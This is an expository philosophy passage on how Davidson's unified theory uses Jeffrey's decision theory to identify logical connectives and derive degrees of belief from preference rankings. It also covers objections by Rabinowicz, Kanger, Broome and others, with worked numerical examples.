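Once the choices are recorded, the observer has a ranking of sentences but knows them only as sounds or marks on cards. To derive degrees of belief from the ranking, the observer must first know which sentence is the negation of which. In *Expressing Evaluations*, Davidson describes someone who would be as pleased to learn that there will be no nuclear war tomorrow as to learn that she will find a quarter in the street, but far more upset to learn that there will be a war than that she will find no quarter. She is almost certain there will be no war, and she hardly expects to find a quarter.

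Suppose each piece of good news is worth 1 to her, and she thinks peace 99.9 per cent likely and the quarter 1 per cent likely. In Jeffrey's theory, the values of a sentence and its negation, weighted by their probabilities, average out to the value of a tautology, which is 0:

no war: 0.999 × 1 + 0.001 × (−999) = 0

a quarter: 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × (−0.01) ≈ 0

So a war is worth −999 to her, and failing to find a quarter is worth about −0.01. The absence of war and finding a quarter tie in her ranking, and only the positions of their negations show how different her degrees of belief are. An observer who can't identify the negations can't use this evidence, and without a tautology the observer has no zero to measure from. Davidson concedes that anyone who calculates probabilities before finding the words for "not", "and" and "or" has already assumed part of the interpretation.

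### One connective that defines the rest

"Not", "and" and "or" are truth-functional connectives, which means that the truth of a sentence built with them depends only on the truth of its parts. Logicians can define all such connectives from a single one, the Sheffer stroke. The sentence p | q means "not both p and q", so it is false only when p and q are both true.

not p: p | p

p and q: (p | q) | (p | q)

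p or q: (p | p) | (q | q)

a tautology: p | (p | p)

"Not both p and p" means "not p". "p and q" is the negation of "not both p and q", and "p or q" means that p and q are not both false. The last line means that p and "not p" are not both true, which holds whatever p is.

An observer who found the stroke in an agent's language could therefore use it to define all the other connectives. English has no single word for the stroke, but any regular way of joining two sentences that expresses it would do, such as "not both … and …". "Neither p nor q" can also define all the others, and Davidson began with that.

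### Neither-nor

Rabinowicz recounts that Davidson proposed a test at a seminar in Kirchberg in the summer of 1978, based on how negation reverses preferences. If a farmer would rather have a dry day than a cake, it seems that he would rather go without the cake than without the dry day. Since "neither p nor p" means "not p", an observer trying to find "neither... nor" should look for a connective | such that the agent prefers p to q exactly when she prefers "q | q" to "p | p".

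But rational preferences can break this rule. Replace the quarter with a twenty-dollar bill, and suppose that finding it is worth 2 and is still only 1 per cent likely. The woman would now be more pleased to learn that she will find the bill than that there will be no war. According to the rule, she should then prefer a war to not finding the bill, but a war is worth −999 to her and not finding the bill about −0.02.

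By Jeffrey's formula, the rule holds when p and q are equally probable. If each has a probability of 0.75, its negation is worth −3 times as much as the sentence, so sentences worth 2 and 1 have negations worth −6 and −3, which reverses their order. This doesn't make the test usable, because the observer needs the negations to compare the probabilities. Rabinowicz instead writes that the rule holds only if p and q are probabilistically independent, meaning that learning one would not change how likely the agent thinks the other is. Davidson had accepted that he needed a way to detect independence from preferences, and thought someone could probably devise one. But independence doesn't seem to be the right condition, because the rule still fails for the woman even if she sees no connection between wars and lost banknotes.

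Independence would be no easier to detect. Rabinowicz cites a proof by the philosopher Isaac Levi that if two sentences are independent under one probability assignment that fits the agent's preferences, they are dependent under infinitely many others that fit equally well. Levi suggested that the observer might use the principle of charity to choose among the assignments. Rabinowicz doubts this, because charity is a rule for giving sentences meanings, and the observer has not yet begun to do that.

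The test has another fault, which information about probabilities would not fix. "Not both p and p" is equivalent to "not p", just as "neither p nor p" is. So the Sheffer stroke ("not both") passes the test whenever "neither-nor" does, and the observer can't tell which of the two they have found.

### Either-or

Davidson tried again in a 1979 autumn lecture in Oslo that he never published, this time looking for the exclusive "or", which joins two sentences into one that is true when exactly one of them is true. If an agent prefers p to q, then "either p or q, but not both" should rank between them, possibly tying with one, because it leaves open which of the two is true. The exclusive "or" was a natural choice because Ramsey's gamble "A if C, B if not C" is roughly "either C and A, or not C and B". Finding it would have been only a start, since it is not enough to define all the other connectives.

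The Swedish philosopher Stig Kanger, who met Davidson in Oslo, showed him that the principle is false. Rabinowicz illustrates the objection with three equally likely states worth 0, 2 and 3. For example, these could be a sealed box being empty, holding a small prize, or holding a large prize. Let p be "the box is empty or holds the small prize", and q be "the box is empty or holds the large prize".

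p: ½ × 0 + ½ × 2 = 1

q: ½ × 0 + ½ × 3 = 1.5

exactly one of p and q: ½ × 2 + ½ × 3 = 2.5

If the box is empty, p and q are both true. Learning that only one of them is true therefore rules out the empty box, which is better news than p or q alone. (A tautology is worth 5/3 on this scale. Taking 5/3 off every value would put it at 0 and leave the order unchanged.)

The principle does hold when p and q cannot both be true, and Rabinowicz suspects that Davidson did not clearly distinguish that case from the general one. But an observer who doesn't know what the sentences mean can't restrict the test to incompatible pairs.

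The box example is one case of a general result. Kanger proved in a 1980 note that the principle fails whenever p, q and their negations all have different values. Rabinowicz's simplified version of the proof supposes that the agent prefers p to q, and writes x for "exactly one of p and q". By the principle, x ranks between p and q. If x is strictly below p, apply the principle again, to p and x. "Exactly one of p and x" is true in the same cases as q, so q ranks between p and x, and is therefore at least as high as x. Since x is also at least as high as q, they tie. So x always ties with either p or q. But "exactly one of not-p and not-q" is true in the same cases as x, so by the same reasoning x also ties with one of the negations. At least two of the four sentences must therefore tie. In the box example they are worth 1, 1.5, 3 and 2, and it is not unusual for an agent to have values like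 these.

### Not both

The test that Davidson finally adopted relies on the limit described earlier, that a rational agent can't prefer both a sentence and its negation to a tautology, or prefer the tautology to both. When he arrived at it is unclear. Rabinowicz says that Davidson presented it in lectures in Uppsala in the spring of 1980, but Rabinowicz and Österberg, reporting on those lectures in *Donald Davidson i Uppsala* (1980), wrote that he had not yet found a method. The text of *A Unified Theory of Thought, Meaning, and Action* in *Problems of Rationality* contains the new test, and Davidson thanks Kanger there for refining it.

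Let | now stand for a connective that the observer has noticed but not interpreted, and write T for t | (t | t), which is a tautology if the connective is the Sheffer stroke. Let ≻ mean "is preferred to" and ≽ mean "is preferred to or ties with". For all sentences s and t, the agent's ranking must satisfy:

if s ≻ T, then T ≽ s | s

if T ≻ s, then s | s ≽ T

In words, if the agent prefers a sentence to the tautology, she does not also prefer its negation to the tautology. If she prefers the tautology to a sentence, she does not also prefer the tautology to its negation. (Davidson uses a longer tautology, but Rabinowicz points out that this one is enough.)

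Suppose a woman's language has a word "ka" that goes between two sentences. If "ka" means "not both", then "the bridge is open ka the bridge is open" means that the bridge is closed, and t ka (t ka t) is equivalent to T. She will not rank both a sentence and its negation above T, so the test requires that she never prefer both s and s ka s to t ka (t ka t). If "ka" means "and", s ka s means s, and t ka (t ka t) means t. "And" therefore fails as soon as she prefers any sentence s to another sentence t, because she then prefers both s and s ka s to t ka (t ka t). The ordinary "or" fails for the same reason.

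Some connectives pass the test when they should not. For example, "if s then s" is always true, so if "ka" means "if … then", the test only compares tautologies. In *Expressing Evaluations*, Davidson excluded this reading by requiring that s | t always tie with t | s. He later required instead that s | s and t | t not tie for at least one pair of sentences, which excludes every connective that makes s | s a tautology. He then claimed that only the Sheffer stroke was left.

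Rabinowicz found two more connectives that pass: "neither-nor", and one that makes a false sentence out of any two sentences. If "|" means either of these, t | (t | t) is a contradiction. Contradictions have no desirability in Jeffrey's theory, so no sentence ranks above or below one, and the two conditions never apply. Rabinowicz therefore adds that at least one sentence must tie with t | (t | t) or rank above it. With that addition, the stroke is the only truth-functional connective that passes.

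### "It is improbable that both"

But the observer doesn't know that the connective is truth-functional. Rabinowicz asks what would happen if it meant "it is impossible that both" or "it is improbable that both". If it meant "it is impossible that both", t | (t | t) would still be true whatever t was, because a sentence can't be both true and impossible. A woman who would be glad to learn that the bridge is open would probably also be sorry to learn that it could not possibly be open. Her preferences might then satisfy all the conditions, and the observer would mistake "impossible" for "not".

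Rabinowicz explains that the Sheffer stroke would be easy to recognise if the observer also knew which sentences the woman holds true and which she holds false. One of his conditions for the stroke is that she holds p | q false exactly when she holds both p and q true. "It is improbable that both" breaks this condition. If she has no idea whether the river is deep or the bridge is open, she may well deny that it is improbable that both are true, without accepting either. Davidson had given up this kind of evidence as too coarse for measuring belief, but that is no reason not to use it to find connectives. An observer can identify which sentences an agent holds true without understanding them, just as an observer can identify which sentences she prefers to be true.

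Rabinowicz's other objection is that the test is circular. It finds the connectives by assuming that the agent values sentences by Jeffrey's averaging. To check that assumption, the observer has to see whether the agent's preferences obey Jeffrey's conditions. These are stated in terms of "not", "and" and "or", so the observer must already have identified the connectives.

People could rank sentences in other ways, for example by the best case, by the worst case, or by what would happen if everything else stayed as it is. Suppose a farmer judges every sentence by its worst case, and a dry day is worth 5 to him and a wet day −5. The worst case of "it rains or it does not" is a wet day, so he ranks this tautology equal to "it rains" and below "it does not rain". His ranking passes the test, and the observer correctly identifies his word for "not". But Jeffrey's method then treats the value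 of the tautology as the average of the values of a wet day and a dry day, weighted by their probabilities. If the tautology is set at 0, a wet day is also at 0 and a dry day is above 0, so the average can be 0 only if a dry day has probability 0. The observer would conclude that the farmer thinks a dry day is impossible, when he may be almost sure of one.

Rabinowicz thinks that Davidson could answer both objections, though he is surprised that Davidson never discusses them. The observer can adopt the hypothesis that the connective is the Sheffer stroke and see whether the rest of the procedure works. If the preferences then satisfy Jeffrey's conditions, the observer can conclude both that the connective was the stroke and that the agent ranks sentences in the way the theory assumes. If they don't, the observer tries another connective, and if every candidate fails, looks for different preference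 data. This would quite quickly expose the worst-case farmer, who always ranks either a sentence or its negation equal to the tautology. In Jeffrey's theory that can't happen unless both are equal to it or the agent is certain which of the two is true, and nobody is certain about everything. However, this approach leaves the observer unsure of the word for "not" until much later in the procedure. Some of Jeffrey's conditions also require more sentences than any language contains, so no observer could confirm them all.

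### When the agent speaks the observer's language

An observer who shares a language with the agent already knows the word for "not", but must still check that the agent's choices fit the logical meanings of "not", "and" and "or", because the calculations depend on it. The main check is whether the agent gives logically equivalent sentences the same rank. Rabinowicz lists this as the one condition Davidson had to add when he replaced Jeffrey's propositions with sentences. For example, "the bridge is open" should tie with "it is not the case that the bridge is not open". "The river is deep or the bridge is open" should tie with "the bridge is open or the river is deep". It should also tie with "it is not the case that the river is shallow and the bridge is closed", provided that "shallow" and "closed" mean only "not deep" and "not open".

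Rewordings like these are the best place to start because they add no detail, and extra detail can change how likely an event seems. If the agent consistently ranks a third sentence between the two versions, she is not treating them as equivalent.

A mismatch may come from the meaning of a word rather than from faulty reasoning. People often use "and" to mean "and then", so someone may reasonably prefer "the bridge opened and the road flooded" to "the road flooded and the bridge opened". English speakers also use "or" both inclusively and exclusively, and the box with the prizes can distinguish the two uses. On the inclusive reading, "p or q" is true whatever the box holds, so it is worth 5/3 and should tie with a tautology. On the exclusive reading, it is worth 2.5 and should rank well above a tautology.

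When two sentences can't both be true, "p or q" should rank between them on either reading. But Rabinowicz describes a case in which a cautious person might break this rule while using "or" in the ordinary way. She prefers a guaranteed million dollars to a 90 per cent chance of five million, because she doesn't want to risk getting nothing. Let A be that she gets the million and B that she gets the chance, and suppose she thinks them equally likely. "A or B" then gives her a 50 per cent chance of one million, a 45 per cent chance of five million and a 5 per cent chance of nothing. Since "A or B" already carries some risk of getting nothing, she may prefer to take the slightly larger risk in B for a better chance of five million. She would then rank "A or B" below both A and B. Before deciding that she means something unusual by "or", an observer should try the same comparison with options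 that carry no risk of getting nothing.

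## Calculating degrees of belief from the ranking

With the words for "not", "and" and "or" identified, the observer can apply the rule that connects desirability with probability in Jeffrey's theory. This is the desirability axiom, and Davidson restates it for sentences. If the agent gives no chance to s and t both being true, and some chance to at least one of them, then

des(s or t) = [des(s) × prob(s) + des(t) × prob(t)] ÷ [prob(s) + prob(t)]

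where prob(s) is the agent's degree of belief in s and des(s) is how desirable s is to the agent.

*Decision Theory* (Bradley 2014) illustrates the idea with a trip to the beach. The trip's desirability depends on how desirable the beach is in sunshine and in rain, and on how likely each is if the trip takes place. Suppose someone values a sunny trip at 8 and a wet trip at −4, and gives a probability of 0.3 to taking a sunny trip and 0.1 to taking a wet one. The trip is then worth (0.3 × 8 + 0.1 × (−4)) ÷ 0.4 = 5 to her. The 0.6 probability that she doesn't go makes no difference, because dividing by 0.4 leaves only the probabilities of sun and rain given that she goes, which are three quarters and one quarter.

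### The probability formula

To get a formula for degrees of belief, let t be the negation of s. The two probabilities then add up to 1, so the division drops out:

des(s or not-s) = prob(s) × des(s) + prob(not-s) × des(not-s)

The left side is the desirability of a tautology, which is 0. Writing 1 − prob(s) for prob(not-s) and solving gives

prob(s) = −des(not-s) ÷ [des(s) − des(not-s)]

or, in the form that Davidson uses,

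prob(s) = 1 ÷ [1 − des(s)/des(not-s)]

Suppose a woman would be pleased to learn that a parcel is coming tomorrow and disappointed to learn that none is. If the good news is worth 2 to her and the bad news is worth −1, her degree of belief that a parcel is coming is 1 ÷ (1 + 2), or 1/3. The good news is twice as far from neutral as the bad news, so she must think it half as likely. Only the ratio of the two values matters, so values of 20 and −10 would also give 1/3.

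This is Ramsey's calculation in another form. The tautology is the sure thing, and the two prizes are s being true and s being false. In effect, the woman already holds a gamble on the parcel, and its value to her is the value of her current situation.

The formula also shows why a rational agent can't welcome both a sentence and its negation. If the observer gave the parcel a value of 2 and its absence a value of 1, the agent's degree of belief would come out as −1. An answer below 0 or above 1 means that the observer made a recording error or that the agent doesn't value sentences the way Jeffrey's theory assumes.

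### From an order to numbers

The observer can't use the formula yet, because a ranking shows only that the woman prefers the parcel to the tautology and the tautology to no parcel. It doesn't show that one gap is twice the other.

Some probabilities can be compared without numbers, as with the war and the quarter. Davidson gives the general rule for two sentences that tie above the tautology. If their negations also tie, the sentences are equally probable. Otherwise, the sentence whose negation ranks higher is less probable.

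For unwelcome sentences, the rule is reversed. If two are equally bad, the agent thinks the more likely one is the one she would be more relieved to learn is false. Suppose a leaking roof and a failed car inspection are each worth −1 to her, while a sound roof is worth 3 and a passed inspection is worth 1. By the formula, she thinks the leak is 75 per cent likely and the failed inspection 50 per cent likely.

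To get numbers, the observer needs more structure than the ranking contains. Elliott explains in *The Measurement of Subjective Probability* (2024) that this structure comes from different places in different theories of choice. Each of Ramsey's gambles pairs results with conditions, and an experimenter can swap these parts around. Jeffrey's propositions have no such parts, so the observer has to use logical relations between them, for instance by comparing the rank of "s or t" with the ranks of s and t. If the agent values two incompatible sentences s and t differently but ranks "s or t" level with t, then s adds nothing to the probability-weighted average that gives "s or t" its value, so she must give s no chance of being true.

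Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, describes a similar comparison that shows when two sentences are equally probable. Suppose the agent values two incompatible sentences, A and B, equally, and values a third sentence, C, differently, where C is incompatible with both. If she values "A or C" and "B or C" equally, then A and B are equally probable.

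Suppose the woman expects at most one letter tomorrow. A letter from Anna or Ben would be worth 4 to her, and one from Clara would be worth 10. She gives a letter from Anna a probability of 0.2, one from Ben 0.2, and one from Clara 0.1.

Anna or Clara: (0.2 × 4 + 0.1 × 10) ÷ 0.3 = 6

Ben or Clara: (0.2 × 4 + 0.1 × 10) ÷ 0.3 = 6

If she thought a letter from Ben was twice as likely, at 0.4, "Ben or Clara" would be worth (0.4 × 4 + 0.1 × 10) ÷ 0.5 = 5.2. She would then have less hope, on learning that the letter is from Ben or Clara, that it is from Clara. The observer sees only that she ranks "Anna or Clara" above "Ben or Clara", but can conclude from this that she thinks Ben is more likely than Anna to have written.

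The test should give the same result whichever third sentence the observer uses. Ethan Bolker, who worked out the axioms for Jeffrey's theory, made this one of them and called it impartiality. Broome finds the axiom unsatisfactory in one respect, because the only reason to expect the results to agree is that people average values by probability, and the axioms are supposed to prove that people can be described this way. He adds that the best-known rival theory, by the American statistician Leonard Savage, has an axiom with the same problem. The axiom is at least a useful check for the observer. If Anna and Ben come out equally likely when Clara is the third correspondent, but not when the tax office is, the woman's ranking does not fit the theory.

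The observer can now calculate probabilities by counting equally probable outcomes. If the woman doesn't care how a ten-sided die lands, then "it lands on 1", "it lands on 2" and the rest all tie with the tautology. To compare the probabilities of the first two faces, the observer joins each with "or" to a sentence that matters to her and is incompatible with both, such as "it lands on 3 and a letter comes from Clara". If all ten faces prove equally probable, each has a probability of 0.1, because exactly one of them must come up. Two such dice would let the observer measure probabilities in steps of 0.01.

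The observer calculates desirabilities by halving the gap between two values, as Ramsey did. When two incompatible sentences s and t are equally probable, the value of "s or t" is the midpoint of their values. However, the test for equal probability applies only to sentences that the agent values equally, which leaves no gap to halve. The ranking alone does not determine whether a welcome sentence is exactly as probable as a neutral one, since more than one set of numbers can fit the ranking. The observer has to choose the result of one such comparison, within limits, and the others then follow.

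Suppose the observer decides to count a letter from Anna, worth 4, as equally probable as a letter from Dan, which would leave the woman neither glad nor sorry. "Anna or Dan" is then worth 2. It is also twice as probable as a letter from Anna alone, but the observer can halve its probability by adding a coin toss that the woman doesn't care about. "The letter is from Anna or Dan, and the coin lands heads" is still worth 2, and is as probable as a letter from Ben, which is worth 4. Joining those two with "or" gives a sentence worth 3. Further rounds give 3.5, 2.5 and so on. Once the scale is fine enough, the observer finds where "a parcel is coming" and "no parcel is coming" fall on it, and puts the two values into the formula.

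All this assumes that the observer can always divide a sentence into more detailed possibilities. Bolker's axioms require this, and Broome explains what it implies about value. Savage had treated a refreshing swim with friends as an outcome with a value of its own. But the swimmer might get cramp and drown, so how much she wants to swim depends on how likely she thinks that is. In Jeffrey's theory, the desirability of every sentence depends in this way on the agent's beliefs as well as her desires. A change in her beliefs about cramp can therefore change how desirable swimming is to her, even if she enjoys it as much as ever.

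### Sentences the agent does not care about

The formula fails when the agent doesn't care whether a sentence is true. Suppose the woman thinks it 60 per cent likely that the Volga is longer than the Danube, but doesn't care either way. The sentence and its negation both tie with the tautology, so both have a desirability of 0, and the formula gives 0 ÷ 0, which is consistent with any degree of belief.

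A sentence she is almost sure of also ranks very close to the tautology, but its negation can rank far from it, so the formula still works. If learning that the sun rose this morning is worth 0.01 to her and learning that it did not is worth −1,000, the formula gives a probability of 0.99999. The calculation stops working only when both the sentence and its negation rank close to the tautology.

The calculation becomes unreliable before it fails altogether. Compare two sentences that the agent thinks are as likely to be true as false. One matters to her, with values of 10 if true and −10 if false. The other hardly matters to her, with values of 0.1 and −0.1. Suppose the observer places the neutral point slightly too low, so that every value comes out 0.05 too high.

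The sentence that matters: 9.95 ÷ (10.05 + 9.95) = 0.4975

The sentence that hardly matters: 0.05 ÷ (0.15 + 0.05) = 0.25

The same small mistake barely changes one answer but halves the other. If the values came out 0.15 too high, the second sentence would get a probability of −0.25. The error in the degree of belief equals the error in the neutral point divided by the gap between the values of the sentence and its negation. This mistake is easy to make, for example with an agent who tends to say yes.

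This is a serious limitation, because people have no strong feelings about most of what they believe. It also affects the later steps of Davidson's procedure, because many of the sentences most useful for working out what words mean are about dull matters, such as what is on the table or whether a noise is coming from the roof.

Broome notes that the probabilities of sentences level with the tautology are the same in every set of numbers that fits the ranking. The simple formula therefore fails for the sentences whose probabilities the ranking settles most firmly. The "or" test is one way round this problem, since it works for neutral sentences too. To check whether the woman's degree of belief that the Volga is longer is 0.6, the observer compares "the Volga is longer" with "the die lands on 1 to 6". These could both be true, and the test requires incompatible sentences, so the observer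 instead uses "the Volga is longer and the die lands on 7 to 10" and "the Volga is not longer and the die lands on 1 to 6". If these are equally probable, so are the original two. The third sentence in the test might be "the Volga is longer, the die lands on 1 and a letter comes from Clara". But few people could reliably rank sentences this long, and an observer would need a great many of them.

### Attaching a prize

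A more natural idea is to make the woman care about the Volga by attaching a prize to it. Suppose she would love a holiday but thinks she has only a 1 per cent chance of winning one, whatever the length of the Volga. On her scale a holiday is worth 99 and no holiday −1, which average out to 0. Using only "not", "and" and "or", the observer can build this sentence:

(the Volga is longer and she gets a holiday) or (the Volga is not longer and she gets no holiday)

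It looks like a bet on the Volga. A real bet with these prizes would be worth 0.6 × 99 + 0.4 × (−1) = 59 to her. But the desirability axiom weights the two halves of the sentence by how likely she thinks each is:

the Volga is longer and she gets a holiday: 0.6 × 0.01 = 0.006

the Volga is not longer and she gets no holiday: 0.4 × 0.99 = 0.396

The second half is 66 times as likely as the first. If she learned that the whole sentence was true, she would conclude that she was almost certainly not getting a holiday and that the Volga was therefore not longer. Her degree of belief that it is longer would fall from 0.6 to 0.006 ÷ 0.402, or about 0.015. The sentence is worth only about 0.49 to her. An observer who treated the sentence as a bet would also put her degree of belief at 0.015.

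Broome explains the difference between the two ways of combining prospects. Sentences joined by "or" keep the probabilities they already had in relation to each other. A gamble assigns new ones, and to do this it has to change what causes what. If a coin is to decide whether tomorrow is fine, someone must imagine a world in which coins control the weather. Jeffrey thought it the main advantage of his theory that it asks nobody to imagine such things. The cost is that the observer can't turn an arbitrary sentence into a bet by joining a prize to it. (The sentence about the Volga would behave like a bet if the woman thought the holiday exactly as likely as not, since the chances of the prize would then cancel out. The observer would still have to be sure that she saw no connection between holidays and rivers.)

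What works is a sentence reporting that a bet exists. Davidson's own example is "The agent bets one dollar", where the agent expects to win five dollars if the next card is a club. The desirability of this sentence is an average over the case in which the next card is a club and the case in which it isn't. For the Volga, the sentence might be "she has a contract that gives her a holiday if the Volga is longer, and rules one out if it is not". The observer finds three values: that of the contract, that of the contract together with the Volga's being longer, and that of the contract together with its not being longer. If they are 59, 99 and −1, her degree of belief is

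[59 − (−1)] ÷ [99 − (−1)] = 0.6

Because the gap between the two cases is now 100, an error of 1 in the value of the contract changes the answer by only 0.01.

Davidson points out that a sentence of this kind need not meet the conditions Ramsey placed on gambles. The agent may care about the card, or about the river, for its own sake. She may also think she has some chance of the prize even if she loses the bet. If she kept her 1 per cent chance of a holiday after losing, then losing would be worth 0 instead of −1. The contract would be worth 59.4, and 59.4 ÷ 99 is still 0.6.

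However, the calculation gives her degree of belief in s on the supposition that the contract exists. This matches her actual degree of belief only if learning of the contract would not change it. It might, because people who offer bets often know something. Suppose she thinks that anyone would be half as likely to offer the contract if the Volga were longer, since they would then have to pay for the holiday. Given the contract, her degree of belief that the Volga is longer falls from 0.6 to (0.6 × 0.5) ÷ (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 1), or about 0.43, which is the figure the observer would get. It would be better to describe a contract that someone drew up by lot, or for a long list of questions without looking at the answers.

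An observer who shares the agent's language can use contracts immediately. Davidson's observer can't yet tell which of the agent's sentences reports a contract, so he has to start with sentences she cares about and use them to interpret more of her language before he can return to the sentences she is indifferent to.

### From degrees of belief to holding true

So far the observer has calculated only numerical degrees of belief, but Davidson's later steps also rely on which sentences the agent holds true. He expects the observer to identify the words for "all" and "some" and the sign for identity from patterns among those sentences. For example, someone who holds true "the morning star is Venus" and "the morning star is bright" should also hold true "Venus is bright", whatever "bright" means.

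The obvious way to connect holding a sentence true with degrees of belief is a threshold, so that someone holds a sentence true when their degree of belief in it is at least, say, 0.99. Philosophers call this the Lockean thesis. Easwaran (2015), in *Dr. Truthlove*, shows how it fails when someone combines several beliefs. A person may give a probability of 0.99 to each of two claims but only 0.98 to their conjunction. With three claims the conjunction may fall to 0.97, and with a hundred it may fall to 0. So someone who writes a careful book can have a degree of belief above the threshold in every claim in it, and also in the claim that the book contains at least one mistake.

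A lottery makes the problem clearer. Suppose there are 1,000 tickets, one of which will win, and the woman thinks they all have the same chance. Her degree of belief that any given ticket will lose is 0.999, so with a threshold of 0.99, she holds true for each ticket that it will lose. Her degree of belief that the first five will all lose is 0.995, which is still above the threshold, but for the first eleven it is 0.989, which is below, and for all 1,000 it is 0. She also holds true that one ticket will win, which contradicts the other thousand sentences taken together.

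This could mislead an interpreter. Davidson's policy is to assume that the sentences a speaker holds true are consistent with one another, "up to a point at least". An interpreter who applied this policy strictly here would wrongly conclude that he had misunderstood "lose" or "one", even though the woman's degrees of belief were coherent.

Setting the threshold at 1 would remove the contradiction, but she would then hold almost nothing true. Looking for logical patterns in the degrees of belief themselves works better. If she gives 0.95 to "the morning star is Venus" and 0.95 to "the morning star is bright", she should give at least 0.90 to "Venus is bright", because that conclusion can be false only if at least one of the premises is, and the probability of that is at most 0.10. If an observer finds that her doubt about a conclusion never exceeds her total doubt about the premises, the observer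 has good evidence of a valid inference without having to decide which sentences she accepts outright.

If the observer does want a threshold, it is not clear where to put it. Easwaran counts this among the unanswered questions about degrees of belief. He reverses the usual order by taking yes-or-no belief as basic and treating degrees of belief as a way of summarizing the pattern of an agent's beliefs. His agent gains value R from each true belief and loses value W from each false one. Believing a sentence that is true with probability p is then worth p × R − (1 − p) × W on average, which is above 0 when p is greater than the threshold W ÷ (R + W). The threshold is 0.99 for someone who thinks a false belief is 99 times as bad as a true one is good, and 0.8 for someone who thinks it is four times as bad.

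On this view the threshold depends on how much a person minds being wrong. Her ranking of sentences doesn't show this, because wanting the bridge to be open is different from wanting to be right about whether it is. The observer would have to calculate her degrees of belief first and then see how high they are for the sentences she is willing to assert.

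## How far the choices settle what the agent believes

Two observers could record the same complete ranking, apply the desirability axiom correctly, and still disagree about what the agent believes. In the letters example, the observer had to choose, within limits, how probable a letter from Anna was compared with one from Dan, and each choice leads to different degrees of belief.

### One ranking, two sets of beliefs

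Write P for an agent's degrees of belief and U for its desirabilities, with a tautology at 0. If one pair of P and U fits a ranking, then so does every pair that comes from it by this rule:

P′ = P × (1 + cU)

U′ = aU ÷ (1 + cU)

Here a is any positive number, and c is any number that keeps 1 + cU above 0 for every sentence. Changing a only changes the unit of desirability, but changing c changes the beliefs.

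Suppose a woman has applied to the council for a vegetable plot. She is certain that exactly one of three things will happen: the council gives her a plot (X), she stays on the waiting list (Y), or the council sells the land (Z). The first observer gives these probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, and desirabilities of 2, −0.5 and −4/3. The second observer applies the rule with a = 1 and c = 0.2:

X: P′ = 0.3 × 1.4 = 0.42 and U′ = 2 ÷ 1.4 ≈ 1.43

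Y: P′ = 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 and U′ = −0.5 ÷ 0.9 ≈ −0.56

Z: P′ = 0.3 × 0.733 = 0.22 and U′ = −1.333 ÷ 0.733 ≈ −1.82

The new probabilities still add up to 1. Each observer can now use the desirability axiom to work out the value of every combination.

| Sentence | Value for the first observer | Value for the second observer |
|---|---|---|
| X | 2 | 1.43 |
| X or Y | 0.57 | 0.51 |
| X or Z | 0.33 | 0.31 |
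| tautology | 0 | 0 |
| Y | −0.5 | −0.56 |
| Y or Z | −0.86 | −1.03 |
| Z | −1.33 | −1.82 |

The values fall from top to bottom in both columns, so no choice among these sentences can show which observer is right. But the first observer concludes that the woman thinks she is more likely to stay on the waiting list than to get a plot, and the second concludes the opposite.

The two accounts agree because probability times desirability is the same in both, at 0.6 for X, −0.2 for Y and −0.4 for Z. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson, following the philosopher James M. Joyce, explain that preferences in Jeffrey's theory fix only these products, not the probabilities and desirabilities separately. The second observer takes the woman to be more hopeful about the plot but less keen on it. When c is positive, the second account has her think everything she would welcome more likely but want it less, and think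 everything she would dread less likely but dread it more.

Rabinowicz gives the rule in a more general form with four adjustable numbers, two of which drop out when the tautology stays at 0. As Bradley explains, Bolker proved that no other pairs fit if the sentences are numerous enough and the preferences meet Bolker's conditions. The agent's beliefs can then vary only through the number c.

Some comparisons between beliefs stay the same whatever the value of c. If two sentences are equally desirable, the rule multiplies both probabilities by the same factor. So if a letter from Anna and a letter from Ben would please the woman equally, and one observer concludes that she thinks Ben is twice as likely as Anna to have written, every other observer will conclude the same. For a neutral sentence the factor is 1, which explains Broome's point that the ranking determines its probability.

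So Hattiangadi and Stefánsson overstate the problem. They claim that the ranking leaves open which of two logically independent sentences the agent thinks more likely, as long as neither has a product close to 0. In their example, an agent called Karla considers "it will snow in London and I will have a successful career" and the same sentence about Copenhagen. The example works only if Karla cares where it snows. If she doesn't care about snow and sees no connection between snow and her career, she desires the two sentences equally, and the ranking settles which she thinks more likely.

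The best and worst things at stake also limit how far observers can disagree. In the example of the plot, 1 + cU must stay above 0. When U is 2, this requires c to be above −0.5, and when U is −4/3, it requires c to be below 0.75. Within those limits, the probability of getting a plot can be anything between 0 and 0.75, but staying on the waiting list is always more likely than the sale of the land.

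Now suppose the woman's ranking also includes a triumph worth 1,000 and a disaster worth −1,000, both of which she thinks barely possible. Then c must lie between −0.001 and 0.001, and the probability of getting a plot between 0.2994 and 0.3006. The observers must now agree on whether she thinks the plot or the waiting list is more likely. Both extremes are necessary, because the disaster limits c only from above and the triumph only from below. An observer would also have to place them accurately on the same scale as vegetable plots, which would be hard with real people. Still, if an agent's hopes and fears range widely enough, the remaining range of c matters little for everyday beliefs.

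### Whether this is only a change of units

Rabinowicz describes the failure of choices to fully settle an agent's beliefs as a drawback that Davidson was quite willing to accept. According to Hattiangadi and Stefánsson, Davidson accepted in 1991 that many interpretations of an agent could be equally acceptable, and suggested that they differed in the way the Fahrenheit and Centigrade scales do.

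The comparison doesn't fit Jeffrey's theory well. Switching thermometers never changes which of two rooms reads as warmer, but the two observers disagree about which of two things the woman thinks more likely. They also disagree about the relative sizes of gaps. For the first observer, getting a plot is four times as far from neutral as staying on the waiting list, and for the second it is about 2.6 times as far.

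Davidson could answer that only the points on which all acceptable interpretations agree are facts about the agent. There would then be no fact about whether the woman thinks the plot or the waiting list more likely. That might be true of someone who had never thought about it, but she may have a firm opinion that she would state at once if asked. David Lewis, who held a view close to Davidson's, wanted any remaining indeterminacy to match real confusion in the agent, such as a compulsive thief's confusion about what he wants. Lewis thought that if there was more indeterminacy than that, philosophers had not yet found all the constraints on interpretation.

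Hattiangadi and Stefánsson doubt that anyone will find them. They are arguing against interpretationism, the view that an agent believes, desires and means whatever an ideal interpreter would conclude from the physical facts about it, including how it would behave in any situation. If this view is to explain how physical facts determine beliefs, those facts have to rule out every wrong interpretation. They argue that every existing theory of choice has at least one of three flaws, which they call a trilemma. It leaves the agent's beliefs open, requires preferences that no ordinary agent has, or relies on evidence that the interpreter couldn't get from the physical facts alone.

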